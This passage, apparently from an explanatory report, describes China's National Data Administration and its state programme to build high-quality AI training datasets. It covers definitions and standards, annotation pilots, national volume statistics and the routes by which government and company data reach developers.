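# China's National Data Administration and the state programme for AI training datasets

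## Why does China have a data agency, and what shortage is it meant to relieve?

The National Data Administration (NDA, 国家数据局) is the Chinese government agency that promotes the supply, trade and use of data. China's leaders proposed it in March 2023 as part of a wider reorganisation of Party and state bodies, which the National People's Congress approved, and it opened on 25 October. It belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, which is in charge of economic planning. Liu Liehong, who came from the state telecoms operator China Unicom, became director in July 2023. Liu was still director in late November 2026, when 第一财经's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏赴黑龙江省调研数字中国建设工作* (2026) reported Liu's tour of universities and computing centres in Harbin.

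Much of the NDA's work now concerns AI. The agency leads a state programme to build "high-quality datasets" (高质量数据集), the official term for processed data that developers can use directly to train a model and that improves the model's performance. The programme concentrates on industry datasets, each serving one sector, such as healthcare, farming or manufacturing.

The agency's job is development. It took over several tasks from older bodies, including promoting smart cities and the exchange of information between industries, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) still regulates online content, data security and generative AI services. The NDA can therefore write plans, sponsor standards and run pilots, but it cannot by itself lift a content or security rule that keeps a firm from releasing its records. It issued its first large programme, the *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data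 Factor of Production ×"*, jointly with the CAC, the science ministry, the industry ministry and other bodies.

### Data as a factor of production

A factor of production is an input used to make goods and services, such as land, labour or capital. In April 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, added data to the official list as a fifth factor, after technology. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, traces the idea to the five-year plan of 2016, which defined data as a "basic strategic resource".

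Labelling data an input like land means that somebody must be able to hold, price and transfer it, which gives the state a reason to build institutions for doing so. For example, since January 2024 Chinese firms have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets, whereas under international and American rules a firm writes off the cost of data it generates itself.

Unlike land, data often has no clear owner. A machine-tool maker, the factory that bought the tool and the software firm that logs its output may all have a claim on the same readings, and each can keep a copy. The "Data Twenty Articles", a 2022 policy framework, laid the groundwork for property rights, exchange, revenue sharing and governance. Chinese policy avoids having to name a single owner by dividing the claim into rights to hold, use and operate data. In *国家数据局出手 六大行动给AI装上"优质数据引擎"* (郭, 2026), the Tsinghua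 University law professor Shen Weixing explains that the holder controls the data, the user may process it internally, and the operator may supply it to others. In June 2026 the NDA was still instructing officials to put this separation into practice, so the market lagged behind the written rules.

Outside observers also see motives other than economic growth. The commission notes that Beijing made room for trade in data only after it had passed three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which gave the state broad control over what firms do with data. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, goes further and ties the dataset programme to social control, citing its coverage of public security and social credit (the official schemes for recording whether people and firms comply with rules). Those are two of the nineteen sectors on the NDA's list,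 which also includes weather services and tourism, and the measures in the plan mostly concern standards, labelling and sales. The longer history of Chinese data policy supports Hoffman's reading more than the plan itself does.

### Four shortages

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a unit of text that averages a few bytes, across a vast body of general material. Breadth and volume matter most at this stage. Post-training then uses smaller, more specialised datasets. These contain either worked answers for the model to imitate (instruction fine-tuning) or tasks on which a person or a program scores its attempts (reinforcement learning). "China is short of data" can mean four different things, depending on the stage and the kind of machine being trained.

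Pre-training uses general Chinese text, such as web pages, books, newspapers, encyclopaedias and forum posts. The complaint is that too little of this text is open to developers.

Expert-made post-training data hardly exists until somebody pays for it. Examples include a doctor's written reasoning behind a diagnosis, or a mathematician's marking of the step at which a proof goes wrong. The scarce input is qualified people's time. The NDA has moved towards this kind of data. At a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026, officials described data annotation as shifting from simple labels to labelling whole processes, with experts deeply involved (邱, 2026, *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*, People's Daily).

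Industry records present nearly the opposite problem, because the data exists in enormous quantities but few developers can use it. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) cites a national survey that put China's data output in 2025 at 52.26 zettabytes, about 27% of the world total, with enterprises responsible for about 90% of the increase. (A zettabyte is a million petabytes, the unit in which the NDA reports the volume of datasets.) Lu Chuncong, who heads the China Academy of Industrial Internet, told 郭 that a typical medium-sized smart factory has 1,200 to 1,500 points at which people, machines and materials connect to its systems, that China has more than six million manufacturing companies, and that the use of their data is still at an early stage. Multiplying those two figures would not give a valid total, because small workshops are not smart factories. Lu also said that in many factory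 upgrades, most of the project's money went on gathering, cleaning, labelling and managing data.

Robots need physical-world data to learn to grasp, carry or assemble things, and the web contains little of it in usable form. 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of wanted datasets from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, gives a good idea of what developers need. It opens with embodied AI (AI that controls robots or other machines) and world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. One entry is for first-person video of hands handling objects. Another is for recordings from a robot gripper that combine depth readings, colour images and the force at the gripper with time stamps, positions and labels for tasks and errors. A further entry covers human video, remotely operated robots and simulation, with a required label accuracy of 99%. Web crawlers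 cannot collect this data, so people have to wear the cameras and steer the robots, or build a simulator good enough to replace that work.

These shortages need different remedies, and progress on one is little evidence of progress on the others. For example, another petabyte of sensor logs does not help a team that lacks worked examples of medical reasoning.

### How scarce is Chinese text?

People usually cite two percentages as evidence of a shortage of general Chinese text. W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites, estimates that 1.3% of web content is in Chinese. The share is about 4.8% in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for pre-training. Both shares look tiny given that China has about a sixth of the world's people.

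One figure is nearly four times the other because they measure different things. W3Techs reports the share of surveyed websites in each language, so Zhihu, a question-and-answer site with a vast number of pages, counts the same as a small restaurant's site. Common Crawl counts pages by the main language that software detects on each. That is closer to what a developer needs, but it covers only the pages that one crawler managed to fetch. The crawler does not log in to any site, and it also collects advertising spam and duplicate pages.

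The two percentages support the claim that Chinese is underrepresented on the open web relative to the number of people who write it, but they don't show how much usable text exists or how far the shortage holds back a model. Measuring the usable text would require a count of the Chinese tokens left after a developer had removed duplicates and junk, plus an estimate of the good material that crawlers miss. Even 4.8% of one monthly Common Crawl release, which has roughly two billion pages, is about 100 million pages. Chinese developers also train on English text, and much of what a model learns from it about physics or programming carries over to Chinese.

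Three explanations are commonly given for the shortage, and the first is closed platforms. A great deal of Chinese writing and video is inside apps such as WeChat, Tencent's messaging and publishing service, and Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, where outside crawlers mostly cannot reach it. Tencent and ByteDance build AI models themselves and have access to the data on their own platforms, though privacy law limits what they may do with it, so the closure causes a shortage for their rivals more than for the country as a whole.

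Publishers also refuse to hand over books and journals, and the NDA has wavered over whether developers should need their permission. In April 2026 it published a draft of its main dataset plan, available in English as the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). The draft proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright", which would have let developers train on more works without asking. The final text of June, printed in 第一财经's *国家数据局印发实施方案，推进行业高质量数据集建设行动* (2026), drops the phrase. Instead, it promises better rules for the use of data in training, "orderly" use of copyrighted works, and improved arrangements for authorisation and for sharing the proceeds. That sounds like licensing, and it leaves publishers in a stronger position than the draft would have.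 In *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China took the change as a sign that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property in AI.

Some public archives have also shrunk. The number of rulings that Chinese courts publish online reportedly fell from 23 million in 2020 to 3 million in 2023. The commission says that in the early 2020s the government also cancelled official economic data series and banned private estimates that made the economy look bad. Part of the state is therefore taking text out of circulation while another part campaigns for more supply. This is a loss for anyone training a legal or financial model, but it probably matters less for general pre-training, because rulings are repetitive and whoever copied the older ones still has them.

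### The plans from 2024 to 2028

The NDA's first large programme, "Data Factor ×", covers 2024 to 2026. The multiplication sign stands for the hope that data will raise the output of the other factors of production. The programme aimed to break down bureaucratic and other barriers to the flow of data in fields such as manufacturing, agriculture, transport, finance, research and healthcare. It included training large models for particular sectors as one of several uses for the data.

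In 2025 AI became central to the NDA's work. 高 (2025) reported for Xinhua, in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, that the NDA worked with 26 ministries to choose 72 lead firms and organisations (链主单位, literally the heads of supply chains) and gave out 140 dataset-building tasks, in established fields such as science and education and in newer ones such as embodied AI. The idea is that a dominant organisation can get its suppliers and customers to take part. In March 2026 the industry ministry launched its own pilot for industry datasets, giving manufacturing a second sponsor (Tang, 2026, *Industrial Data Foundation to Boost AI-powered Manufacturing*).

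The main plan, dated 3 June 2026, followed on 8 June. State television called it the first systematic national deployment of data for AI (卢, 2026, *事关数据赋能人工智能发展 国家层面首次系统部署*). That is fair if the emphasis is on "systematic", since "Data Factor ×" had already made proposals in this area. The plan covers 19 sectors, including scientific research, manufacturing, farming, public security and social credit, which was not in the April draft. It also covers five emerging fields: the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), embodied AI, intelligent driving, "smart ocean" and biomanufacturing.

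The NDA groups the work into six actions, for which People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions to Accelerate the Development* (2026) gives an English summary:

- expand the supply of datasets, including those for AI agents and robots;
- improve annotation, with more automation and more experts;
- raise quality through standards and shared testing;
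- connect datasets to working applications;
- manage datasets over their whole life, with a national catalogue;
- create a paying market, partly through data exchanges, which are state-supervised marketplaces.

Together these should start what the NDA calls a "data flywheel", in which working on a real task shows what data is needed, that data improves a model, and using the model on the task generates data for the next round. For instance, a hospital that corrects a diagnostic model's mistakes as it works also produces training data.

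By the end of 2028, the NDA wants "a batch" of application-tested datasets in key fields, along with batches of showcase uses, innovative data companies, skilled people, tools and standards. Neither the plan nor its April draft attaches numbers to these goals, and the twenty measures under the six actions set no targets for how many datasets to build, how large they should be or how much buyers should spend. Officials will therefore be able to declare the plan fulfilled in 2028 on almost any outcome. One advantage of the vagueness is that local governments have no volume quota to fill with junk.

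General Chinese text is largely outside the plan's scope. The NDA defines the plan's subject as data containing either the general professional knowledge of an industry or its specialised knowledge. The technical standards that Hoffman describes have a separate class for common knowledge from encyclopaedias and internet platforms, which the plan's definition leaves out. The percentages for Chinese on the web, even if accurate, are therefore a poor argument for the plan. Its measures mainly concern industry records, expert annotation and robot data. The commission sees the same emphasis across Chinese data policy. It argues that because the open web is mostly used up, advantage lies in company and physical-world data that nobody can scrape.

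China National Data Group, a centrally owned enterprise that the government opened on 20 October 2026, may widen the scope again. According to Xinhua, it promises both high-quality datasets and corpora, which are large collections of text or other media for training. Its general manager, Chen Ronghui, is a former deputy head of the NDA (Zhao and Cheng, 2026, *New data group to boost digital economy, AI*). According to Stokols (2026), in *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团*, the NDA sets policy and the company carries it out in the market.

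Eight days later the NDA met with its lead firms. According to 钛媒体's *国家数据局召开行业高质量数据集链主工作座谈会*, their first task was to find out what data AI developers need, from their own operations and from others along the supply chain. The NDA gave them this task after the 2025 round of dataset-building. At the Xiamen meeting in November, officials said that model companies used to ask whether there was any data, and now ask whether there is enough of the right data, at a high enough quality.

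## How are high-quality datasets defined, labelled and counted?

Under the official definition, a high-quality dataset must be processed and must improve a model's performance. An inspector can judge the processing from the files alone, but the effect on performance depends on the model and the task. The same dataset may greatly help a small diagnostic model and add nothing to a large one that has already learned its contents.

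TC609, the national standards committee for data, which the NDA supervises, issued the definition in August 2025 as part of a set of four technical documents. The documents cover how to build a dataset, which descriptive fields to attach to each record, how to classify datasets and how to evaluate their quality. The fields include where a record came from, what kind of authorisation covers it, whether a machine generated it and what kind of person annotated it.

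None of the four documents was issued as a national standard. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs TC609's secretariat, says in its *SESEC VI Annex SACTC609 Data Standardization Report* (2025) that the committee uses technical documents for urgent needs and for questions still being explored. By November 2025 the committee had eleven approved projects for national standards, none of them on high-quality datasets. A call for pilot projects from 上海市数据局 (2025), Shanghai's data bureau, required each two-year pilot to try out the new documents. In April 2026 the National Data Administration's draft plan still listed national standards for formats, classes, labelling and evaluation as work to do. The draft also broadened the definition so that an industry dataset could qualify by improving AI agents or smart devices, not only models.

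### Three classes

TC609 sorts datasets by the knowledge they contain.

| Class | Intended readers | Typical sources | Annotators | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | The public | Encyclopaedias, question-and-answer sites | Ordinary annotators | Low |
| Industry general knowledge | People who work in the industry | Papers, reports, standards | People with relevant training or experience | Low |
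| Industry professional knowledge | Staff who handle a particular task | A company's internal systems, documents and drawings | Industry experts | High |

Sensitivity here means the risk of making the data public. To classify a dataset, an organisation first considers whether it fits the professional class, then the industry general class, and treats it as general knowledge only if it fits neither. The organisation has no formula for this and weighs seven features together, including the sources, the annotators and how quickly the data goes out of date.

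*高质量数据集实践指南（1.0）*, a practical guide from CCSA TC601, an industry committee on big-data standards, includes a case study of a project on aerospace fasteners, such as bolts, whose data spans two classes. The team used a web crawler to collect research reports, standards, handbooks, papers and patents. These give a model the basics of the subject and are industry general knowledge. Records of fasteners that failed in development, testing or orbit are professional knowledge, and the team restricts who may see them. An encyclopaedia article explaining what a bolt is would be general knowledge.

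Almost all factory data falls into the professional class, because it comes from companies' own machines and management systems. The China Academy of Industrial Internet's *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (2025) therefore subdivides it into five levels, from a single machine to a whole supply chain.

### Testing the data, then the model

An evaluation under the TC609 documents has four stages: preparation, inspection of the dataset, a trial with a benchmark model, and a report. The inspection includes the documentation, which must cover the dataset's basic details, its contents, how its makers built it and how to use it. The data itself must pass eight checks. Its format, security and annotation must follow the rules, its structure must be complete, and its content must be authentic, consistent, clean and of a consistent type. For a set of chest scans, this might mean that every file opens in the same way,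 carries a label from the permitted list and shows a chest.

Five more indicators concern the model the dataset is for. The evaluator asks whether the data is varied, plentiful and recent enough, whether the annotations are accurate, and whether the dataset suits the model. For the trial, CCSA TC601 recommends a fixed model, a fixed test set and a chosen metric, so that the evaluator can quantify the improvement. It also wants a shared testing platform, since results from different test sets are hard to compare.

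Nanjing Steel's dataset for predicting rolling force, the force with which a mill presses a steel plate, illustrates the model test and its main difficulty. According to the China Academy of Industrial Internet, the mill had relied on an imported physical model whose predictions were within 10% of the true force about 84% of the time. The company assembled more than five million records with 122 variables, from steelmaking through to rolling. It then trained an AI model on them, using the model's errors to decide which variables to add or drop. At least 95% of the new model's predictions were within 10% of the true force. This is a useful gain, but the company changed both the data and the model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the dataset. Training the same model with and without the new data would be a cleaner test.

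Some accounts of the TC609 specification give a pass mark of 90 points. The China Electronics Standardization Institute's summary mentions scoring rules for the documentation, the data and the model application but gives no pass mark, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. A single pass mark would mean little unless evaluators scored the same things. The academy's separate framework for factory data has ten main indicators and thirty detailed ones, and evaluators choose which to apply and how to weight them. They may report the result as a score, a grade or a simple pass.

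By November 2025 the secretariat had evaluated datasets from several organisations, including the oil company Sinopec and the power and coal group CHN Energy. The NDA's draft plan set the goal of "one evaluation, nationwide mutual recognition", which suggests that a good result from one evaluator was not yet accepted nationwide.

### The "correct viewpoint"

Official descriptions of quality include political content in two places. One is a set of guidelines, also from August 2025, that the NDA commissioned alongside the technical documents. According to SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, six state institutes wrote them. Hoffman says the guidelines list five marks of quality: large scale, robust security, a "correct" viewpoint, good results and wide application.

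TC609's quality specification also bans illegal content from training data. This includes violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. The twelve official core values include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. "Correct viewpoint" is too vague to measure, but the ban gives an evaluator grounds to fail a dataset.

The ban most affects general text and some legal and social-science collections, because news, history, law and forum posts express viewpoints, while rolling-mill readings and chest scans do not. A model trained on a filtered archive may give a one-sided account of an event because the other documents are missing, and users will find that harder to notice than a refusal to answer. Taken literally, the ban would also exclude collections of abusive posts, which developers need to train content filters.

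Hoffman sees the criteria as a sign that the Party has built political control into the definition of good data. That reading is fair for text but fits factory data less well, because the academy's thirty indicators bar terrorist, discriminatory, misleading and false content and deliberately poisoned data, but do not mention core values.

### One dataset from need to test

TC609's construction guide divides the work into six steps: defining the need, planning, collection, preprocessing, optional annotation and validation with a model. If the model does not perform well enough, the builders return to an earlier step. CCSA TC601 describes how China Communications Construction, a state-owned builder of roads and ports, made a dataset of three-dimensional components. The company is on the secretariat's list of organisations with evaluated datasets, apparently for this one.

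Existing tools could reproduce the shape of a transport structure but were poor at identifying its parts, so there was a need for AI that could do this. During planning, the company designed the storage and drew up a five-level classification of 2,327 component types.

The company collected its own building information models, the digital designs in which engineers record the shape, material and dimensions of every part. Some came from major projects such as the Pinglu Canal. The company also bought component libraries and used material from partners. Software checked each model's geometry and parameters on arrival.

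In preprocessing, the team converted every component into a 3D point cloud, eight pictures from different angles and a text list of its parameters. It also removed noise, aligned coordinates, standardised units and masked some parameters.

Annotation was cheaper than usual because engineers had already recorded each component's type and material when they designed it. Image-captioning and language models turned those entries into descriptions in ordinary language. A program then checked the format, and people checked whether the descriptions matched the objects.

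The dataset contains 59,308 samples totalling 11.8 terabytes (TB), or about 200 megabytes each. In one application, software that automatically reviews new components reached 96.76% accuracy. The case study also reports that designs were completed over 30% faster. It gives no accuracy for a comparable system without the dataset, so the 96.76% figure shows that the data is usable but does not measure the improvement that the official definition requires.

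### Seven cities and a change of method

Annotators add expert knowledge that the files do not already contain. The NDA chose seven cities for its first annotation pilots: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. The NDA reports that their annotation bases had produced 85 petabytes (PB) of labelled data by the end of 2025, which served 260 AI models. By June 2026 the volume was 119 PB and the workforce about 140,000.

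Dividing one figure by the other gives 0.85 TB per worker. As plain text, that would be roughly 200 billion tokens, far more than anyone could read. Most of the volume must therefore be images, video or other bulky material, or data that software labelled with little human help. The number of workers is also a poor measure of expertise, since it doesn't show how many are doctors or engineers.

A label can be as simple as a box around a car in a photograph, but expert annotation requires a judgement or the reasoning behind one. In the academy's example of vibration data from a machine tool, software first divides the recording into start-up, steady cutting, slowing down and abnormal vibration. Engineers who have run such machines then correct the divisions, annotators check each other's work, and specialists review a sample of at least 5%.

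This method can save a lot of time. CCSA TC601 reports that China Unicom worked with a Beijing hospital to label more than 20,000 chest CT scans for 17 types of tuberculosis sign. Software that proposed labels in advance cut the time per case from three or four hours to between 10 and 20 minutes. For 20,000 cases, that reduces the skilled work from 60,000–80,000 hours to about 3,300–6,700. Independent annotators agreed on more than 95% of labels, and experts who reviewed a 10% sample found more than 98% correct. Agreement between annotators is weaker evidence of accuracy if both start from the same machine suggestion, because they may both accept the same mistake.

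China Unicom also claims that the resulting tuberculosis model is more than 99.99% accurate, which is hard to believe. Even if the company had tested the model on 20,000 new scans and found no errors, it could say with 95% confidence only that the accuracy was above about 99.985%. A convincing test would need about 30,000 scans with no errors.

The National Data Administration's April 2026 draft plan proposed wider use of three ways to divide labelling work: a model labels and a person corrects, a person labels and a model checks, or one model labels and another checks. Using only models is the cheapest option, but it can add little expertise that the models lack. For worked reasoning and specialist knowledge, the draft called for a system to certify and register experts, who would contribute to instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also planned more pilot zones but warned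 local governments against copying one another with low-level projects.

### What the national totals measure

The NDA publishes running totals of the number of high-quality datasets in the country and their combined volume. The last two columns below are calculated from these totals.

| Date | Datasets | Volume (PB) | Average size (TB) | Added volume per added dataset (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
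| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 | 11.4 | – |
| End of 2025 | 100,000 | 890 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| March 2026 | 116,000 | 960 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 | 13.0 | 151 |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 | 14.4 | 42 |

The NDA reported 35,000 high-quality datasets for June 2025, two months before TC609 issued its tests, so those datasets cannot have entered the total by passing them. The totals also do not show how many datasets have passed since. The label covers a wide range of material. The NDA's first 104 exemplary cases, for example, include a dataset of public credit files and another for inspecting power stations (Jiangsu Provincial Government, *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset*, 2025).

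Annotation output in the seven cities rose by 34 PB in the first half of 2026, while the national total rose by 675 PB. If the two counts are comparable, the cities contributed at most about 5% of the national increase.

The jump in the spring of 2026 is the oddest feature of the series. Between March and June, the number of datasets rose by about 4,000 and the volume by 605 PB. That is about 150 TB for each added dataset, compared with an earlier average of about 8 TB. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because the increase from March to August, which avoids the round June figure, was 10,000 datasets and 855 PB, still about 86 TB each.

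Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true:

- A few very large collections may have joined the total, such as satellite images, driving video or robot recordings. Sizes like this do occur: China Unicom's four medical collections, including the CT scans, come to 100 TB.
- Existing datasets may have grown, in which case much of the added volume does not belong to the added datasets at all.
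- The 4,000 is a net figure. If agencies merged or removed small datasets during the quarter, the number of new ones was higher.
- The NDA may have changed what it counts or how it collects the figures. A national dataset platform with monitoring functions began a trial on 29 April, though the timing alone proves nothing.
- Some organisations may have reported raw data along with the finished product. In a drone survey that CCSA TC601 describes, 11.2 TB of raw recordings became 4.74 TB after processing, so including the originals would more than triple the reported size.

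The totals do not show which of these happened. A breakdown by data type and source would largely answer the question, and TC609's format document already includes the fields needed to produce one.

Volume is also a poor measure of the supply of text. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens, enough to pre-train a large language model, takes up about 120 TB (0.12 PB) at four bytes a token. The August 2026 total is some 15,000 times larger. Distinct text can account for only a very small part of it, and the rest must be images, video, scans, sensor readings, three-dimensional models and perhaps duplicates.

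Small datasets can still be useful. The China Academy of Industrial Internet describes a China Unicom collection of business-analysis questions that raised a model's accuracy in understanding such questions from 81% to 98%. The collection contains 520 million tokens, or about two gigabytes. The August total is nearly a billion times that size.

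## How is data held by governments and firms supposed to reach developers?

A dataset can count towards the national total even if only the organisation that built it can use it. Chinese policy gives outside developers four ways to obtain data: public data from government bodies, purchases through data exchanges, a national catalogue, and corpora pooled by several institutions. Only open government data and some of the pooled corpora come as files that developers can download.

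### Public data: open or licensed

Public data is the data that Party and government bodies, and organisations such as utilities, produce while doing official work or providing public services. In October 2024 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued *关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见* (2024), opinions on making more use of this data. Agencies may share data with one another, publish it, or license an operator to process it and sell the results (authorised operation). At the launch, Liu Liehong said the main problem was on the supply side, where holders of data did not dare, did not want or did not know how to supply it (央视网's *国家数据局解读《关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见》* (2024)).

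Open data is free, though some platforms require an account registered in China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites a Fudan University count of 478,205 open datasets on 257 local and provincial platforms in 2025, more than the 363,521 on the American government's data.gov. But 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023, though quality may have improved since. The 2024 opinions told agencies to make open data more complete, accurate, timely and machine-readable, as developers need it to be for training.

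Authorised operation is for data that agencies will not publish. Chen Ronghui, then deputy head of the NDA, called it "a useful complement" to open data (Fan, 2025, *China working to boost 'authorized operation of public data'*). The detailed rules are in *公共数据资源授权运营实施规范（试行）* (2025), which took effect in March 2025 along with the NDA's measures on registration. A notice from the planning commission and the NDA (2025) covers fees.

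Jingdezhen, a city known for porcelain, has published a licensing plan, *景德镇市公共数据资源授权运营实施方案（试行）*, that shows how the parts fit together. Suppose its tourism bureau holds visitor records that a software firm wants for training a travel assistant. Under the city's plan and the national rules, the data would travel as follows:

1. The city's digital economy centre, which organises the licensing, lists the records in a catalogue and states how often the bureau updates them. If some of them came from another agency, that agency must consent.
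2. Once the city government has approved the plan, the centre chooses an operator by tender or another competitive procedure. National rules limit a licence to five years, and Jingdezhen grants three. Its operator takes on all the city's public data, though other cities may license by field or by use.
3. The centre registers the data and the operator registers the products it makes. Under the measures from the NDA (国家数据局), an entry normally lasts three years and is renewable.
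4. The operator cleans and processes the records in a controlled environment, protecting personal information, and produces something it can sell, such as a dataset of anonymised visits.
5. Planning officials set the most revenue the operator may earn, the licensing body caps the price of each product, and the operator charges no more than the cap. Products for public administration or public welfare are free.
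6. The software firm buys the dataset and combines it with its own. The operator may not take part in this further development, directly or indirectly.

The last rule stops the operator from using its privileged access to compete with its customers. It also gives the operator little reason to learn what AI developers need, beyond what they will pay for. The price caps matter because a company licensed to handle a whole city's data has no local rival.

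Datong's plan, *大同市公共数据资源授权运营实施方案*, has a similar chain of source agency, managing department, operator and developer. Both cities' documents describe intended arrangements and do not show how much data has reached users.

The rules suit services built on government data better than they suit model training. They strictly control the direct sale of raw government data that is not already lawfully public. A bank checking a borrower may need only a score or a yes-or-no answer, which an operator can supply without handing over the records, but a developer training a model usually needs the records themselves or permission to train inside the controlled environment. The commission's examples of public data in use are mostly applications rather than training datasets. In Wuhan, for instance, traffic data helped to improve drug deliveries and warehouse management.

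### Exchanges and private deals

Firms and agencies that want to sell data can list it on an exchange. The buyer normally registers as a company and agrees terms with the seller, while the exchange verifies the participants and logs the transaction. Exchanges also bring in other firms to clean, value or legally review the data.

According to the commission, the share of data transactions that went through official exchanges or were registered with them rose from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024. Registered transactions can include deals that two firms negotiated privately and recorded afterwards. The commission also puts the whole market at over 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) a year, so a 20% share would be at least 40 billion yuan. Yet its figures for the Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing exchanges add up to only about 10 billion yuan for 2023. Smaller exchanges, growth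 in 2024 and privately negotiated deals may explain the gap, but the 20% figure probably overstates the share sold through the exchanges themselves.

Most data still changes hands through bilateral agreements, which let a seller choose a partner who is not a competitor and limit how that partner uses the data. Quality is also hard to advertise, because a buyer wants to inspect a dataset before paying but may no longer need to buy it after seeing all of it. The commission says listings are often duplicates or of low quality, and that large technology firms keep their best data private because it gives them an advantage. The crackdown on their industry that began in 2020 also left these firms wary of state-run services.

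Hoffman points out that the Data Security Law of 2021 requires exchanges to give data to the police and state security when asked. The law also binds other organisations that hold data, so using a private contract instead does not avoid the requirement, but an exchange's log makes it easier for officials to find out who holds which data.

The June 2026 plan, as printed by 第一财经, encourages subscriptions, custom datasets and access through software interfaces. It also encourages swapping data for other data or for a trained model. A factory that has no use for a small payment, for example, might prefer a model that predicts when its machines will fail.

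### Who may sell what

Some of the reluctance to share data comes from uncertainty about rights. In *数据产权登记凭证将至 折射产业发展新机遇* (2026), 环球网 quotes Xuan Liang, a digital manager at China Southern Power Grid, which combines its electricity data with weather, geographic and supply-chain data. Xuan said that no clear rule had settled who owned the combined result, and that partners commonly feared losing control of their rights once they had shared their data.

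The NDA's trial registration rules of July 2026, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）*, let an applicant register separate rights to hold, use and operate data. The right to use data includes making new data from it, and the right to operate it includes giving it away as well as selling it. Several parties can hold the same right over the same data at once. Registration is voluntary, and what an applicant can register depends on where the data came from.

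| Origin of the data | Hold | Use | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own lawful business activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public web pages lawfully collected by software | Yes | Yes | No |
| A product made from such pages that does not substantially replace the source's own product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data combined by several partners, where the contract is silent | Yes | Yes | With the partners' consent |
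| Data processed on a client's behalf, unless law or contract provides otherwise | No | No | No |
| Raw data from Party and government bodies | No | No | No |

Under the second row, a company that lawfully crawls public websites may register a right to train AI on what it collects, but not a right to resell the pages. The crawler must not have broken effective technical barriers, disrupted the site or harmed anyone's rights. Under the fifth row, a labelling contractor cannot register a client's data as its own just because its staff annotated it. An operator licensed to process government data can register the finished product, but must first enter it on the separate platform for public data.

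The registration body examines the application, publishes the main details for five working days and, if no objection succeeds, issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. Exchanges and similar services must accept the certificate and may not repeat the checks or charge again without good reason. This should lower the cost of a sale, and it gives Xuan's partners a default rule. But the certificate is only evidence of a right, so a rival can still challenge it in court or through arbitration, and it does not oblige anyone to sell.

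### Borrowing against data

A certificate can also support a loan or an entry on a balance sheet. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded data assets worth 3.8 billion yuan. By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had also recorded data assets, and over 300 of them were local state-owned enterprises. The commission says some wanted to make their finances look stronger.

An ordinary asset-backed security gives investors a claim on a pool of future payments, such as car loan repayments. Chinese securities of this kind linked to data had reached a cumulative 20 billion yuan by May 2026, but repayment mostly depended on money from sources other than data. The first to rely on data income alone, worth 532 million yuan, came out that month with a guarantee from a state-owned financial company.

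In June the authorities stopped approving new data-backed securities. Underwriting standards were doubtful, and many issuers were local government financing vehicles, companies that borrow on behalf of local governments. They were using the securities to get round limits on debt. The NDA's dataset plan, dated the same month, still encouraged such securities. Financial activity is not a reliable sign of data supply, since a local firm can borrow against a dataset that no developer has trained on.

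### The national dataset platform

The National Dataset Management Service Platform, on trial since April 2026, is meant to help developers find datasets. The National Data Development Research Institute runs it under the NDA's guidance. Suppliers can list their datasets and have them evaluated, users can search the listings, and officials can monitor dataset construction.

The platform is designed to be "physically distributed, logically centralised", a phrase that dates from a 2015 plan for sharing data between government departments. For example, a hospital in Chengdu and a steelmaker in Nanjing keep their files on their own servers, while a common catalogue describes both sets of files. Local governments and industries can have their own sections of the platform or connect systems they already run.

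Hoffman says the platform is meant to aggregate data from across government for AI training. The plan itself is narrower and calls for connecting catalogues and information about supply and demand. A central catalogue makes data easier for the state to trace, but it does not require all the files to be in one place.

A developer who finds an entry must still get the holder's permission and agree on price and use. The holder might send a copy of the data or let the developer train a model on the holder's own machines. The plan encourages the second approach through "trusted data spaces", shared systems that enforce rules on who can do what with the data. This protects the records but makes it harder to combine them with data from many other sources, as general pre-training requires.

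By August 2026 the platform had published more than 1,700 datasets, according to 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026), a market news item marked as AI-generated. That is about 1.3% of the 126,000 that the NDA counts nationally, so a developer searching the national catalogue that summer would have missed nearly all of them. The share is low partly because the platform had been open for only four months. Other datasets may be available through exchanges or direct contracts.

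A plan from three ministries aims to make most public data, corporate disclosures and personal data discoverable in one catalogue by 2029, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*. Construction will not begin until 2027.

### Shared corpora

General text reaches developers mainly by another route. In July 2023 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and other organisations founded an alliance to pool material for training large models. The ten founders included the national broadcaster China Media Group, People's Daily Online, the National Meteorological Centre and two Shanghai media groups.

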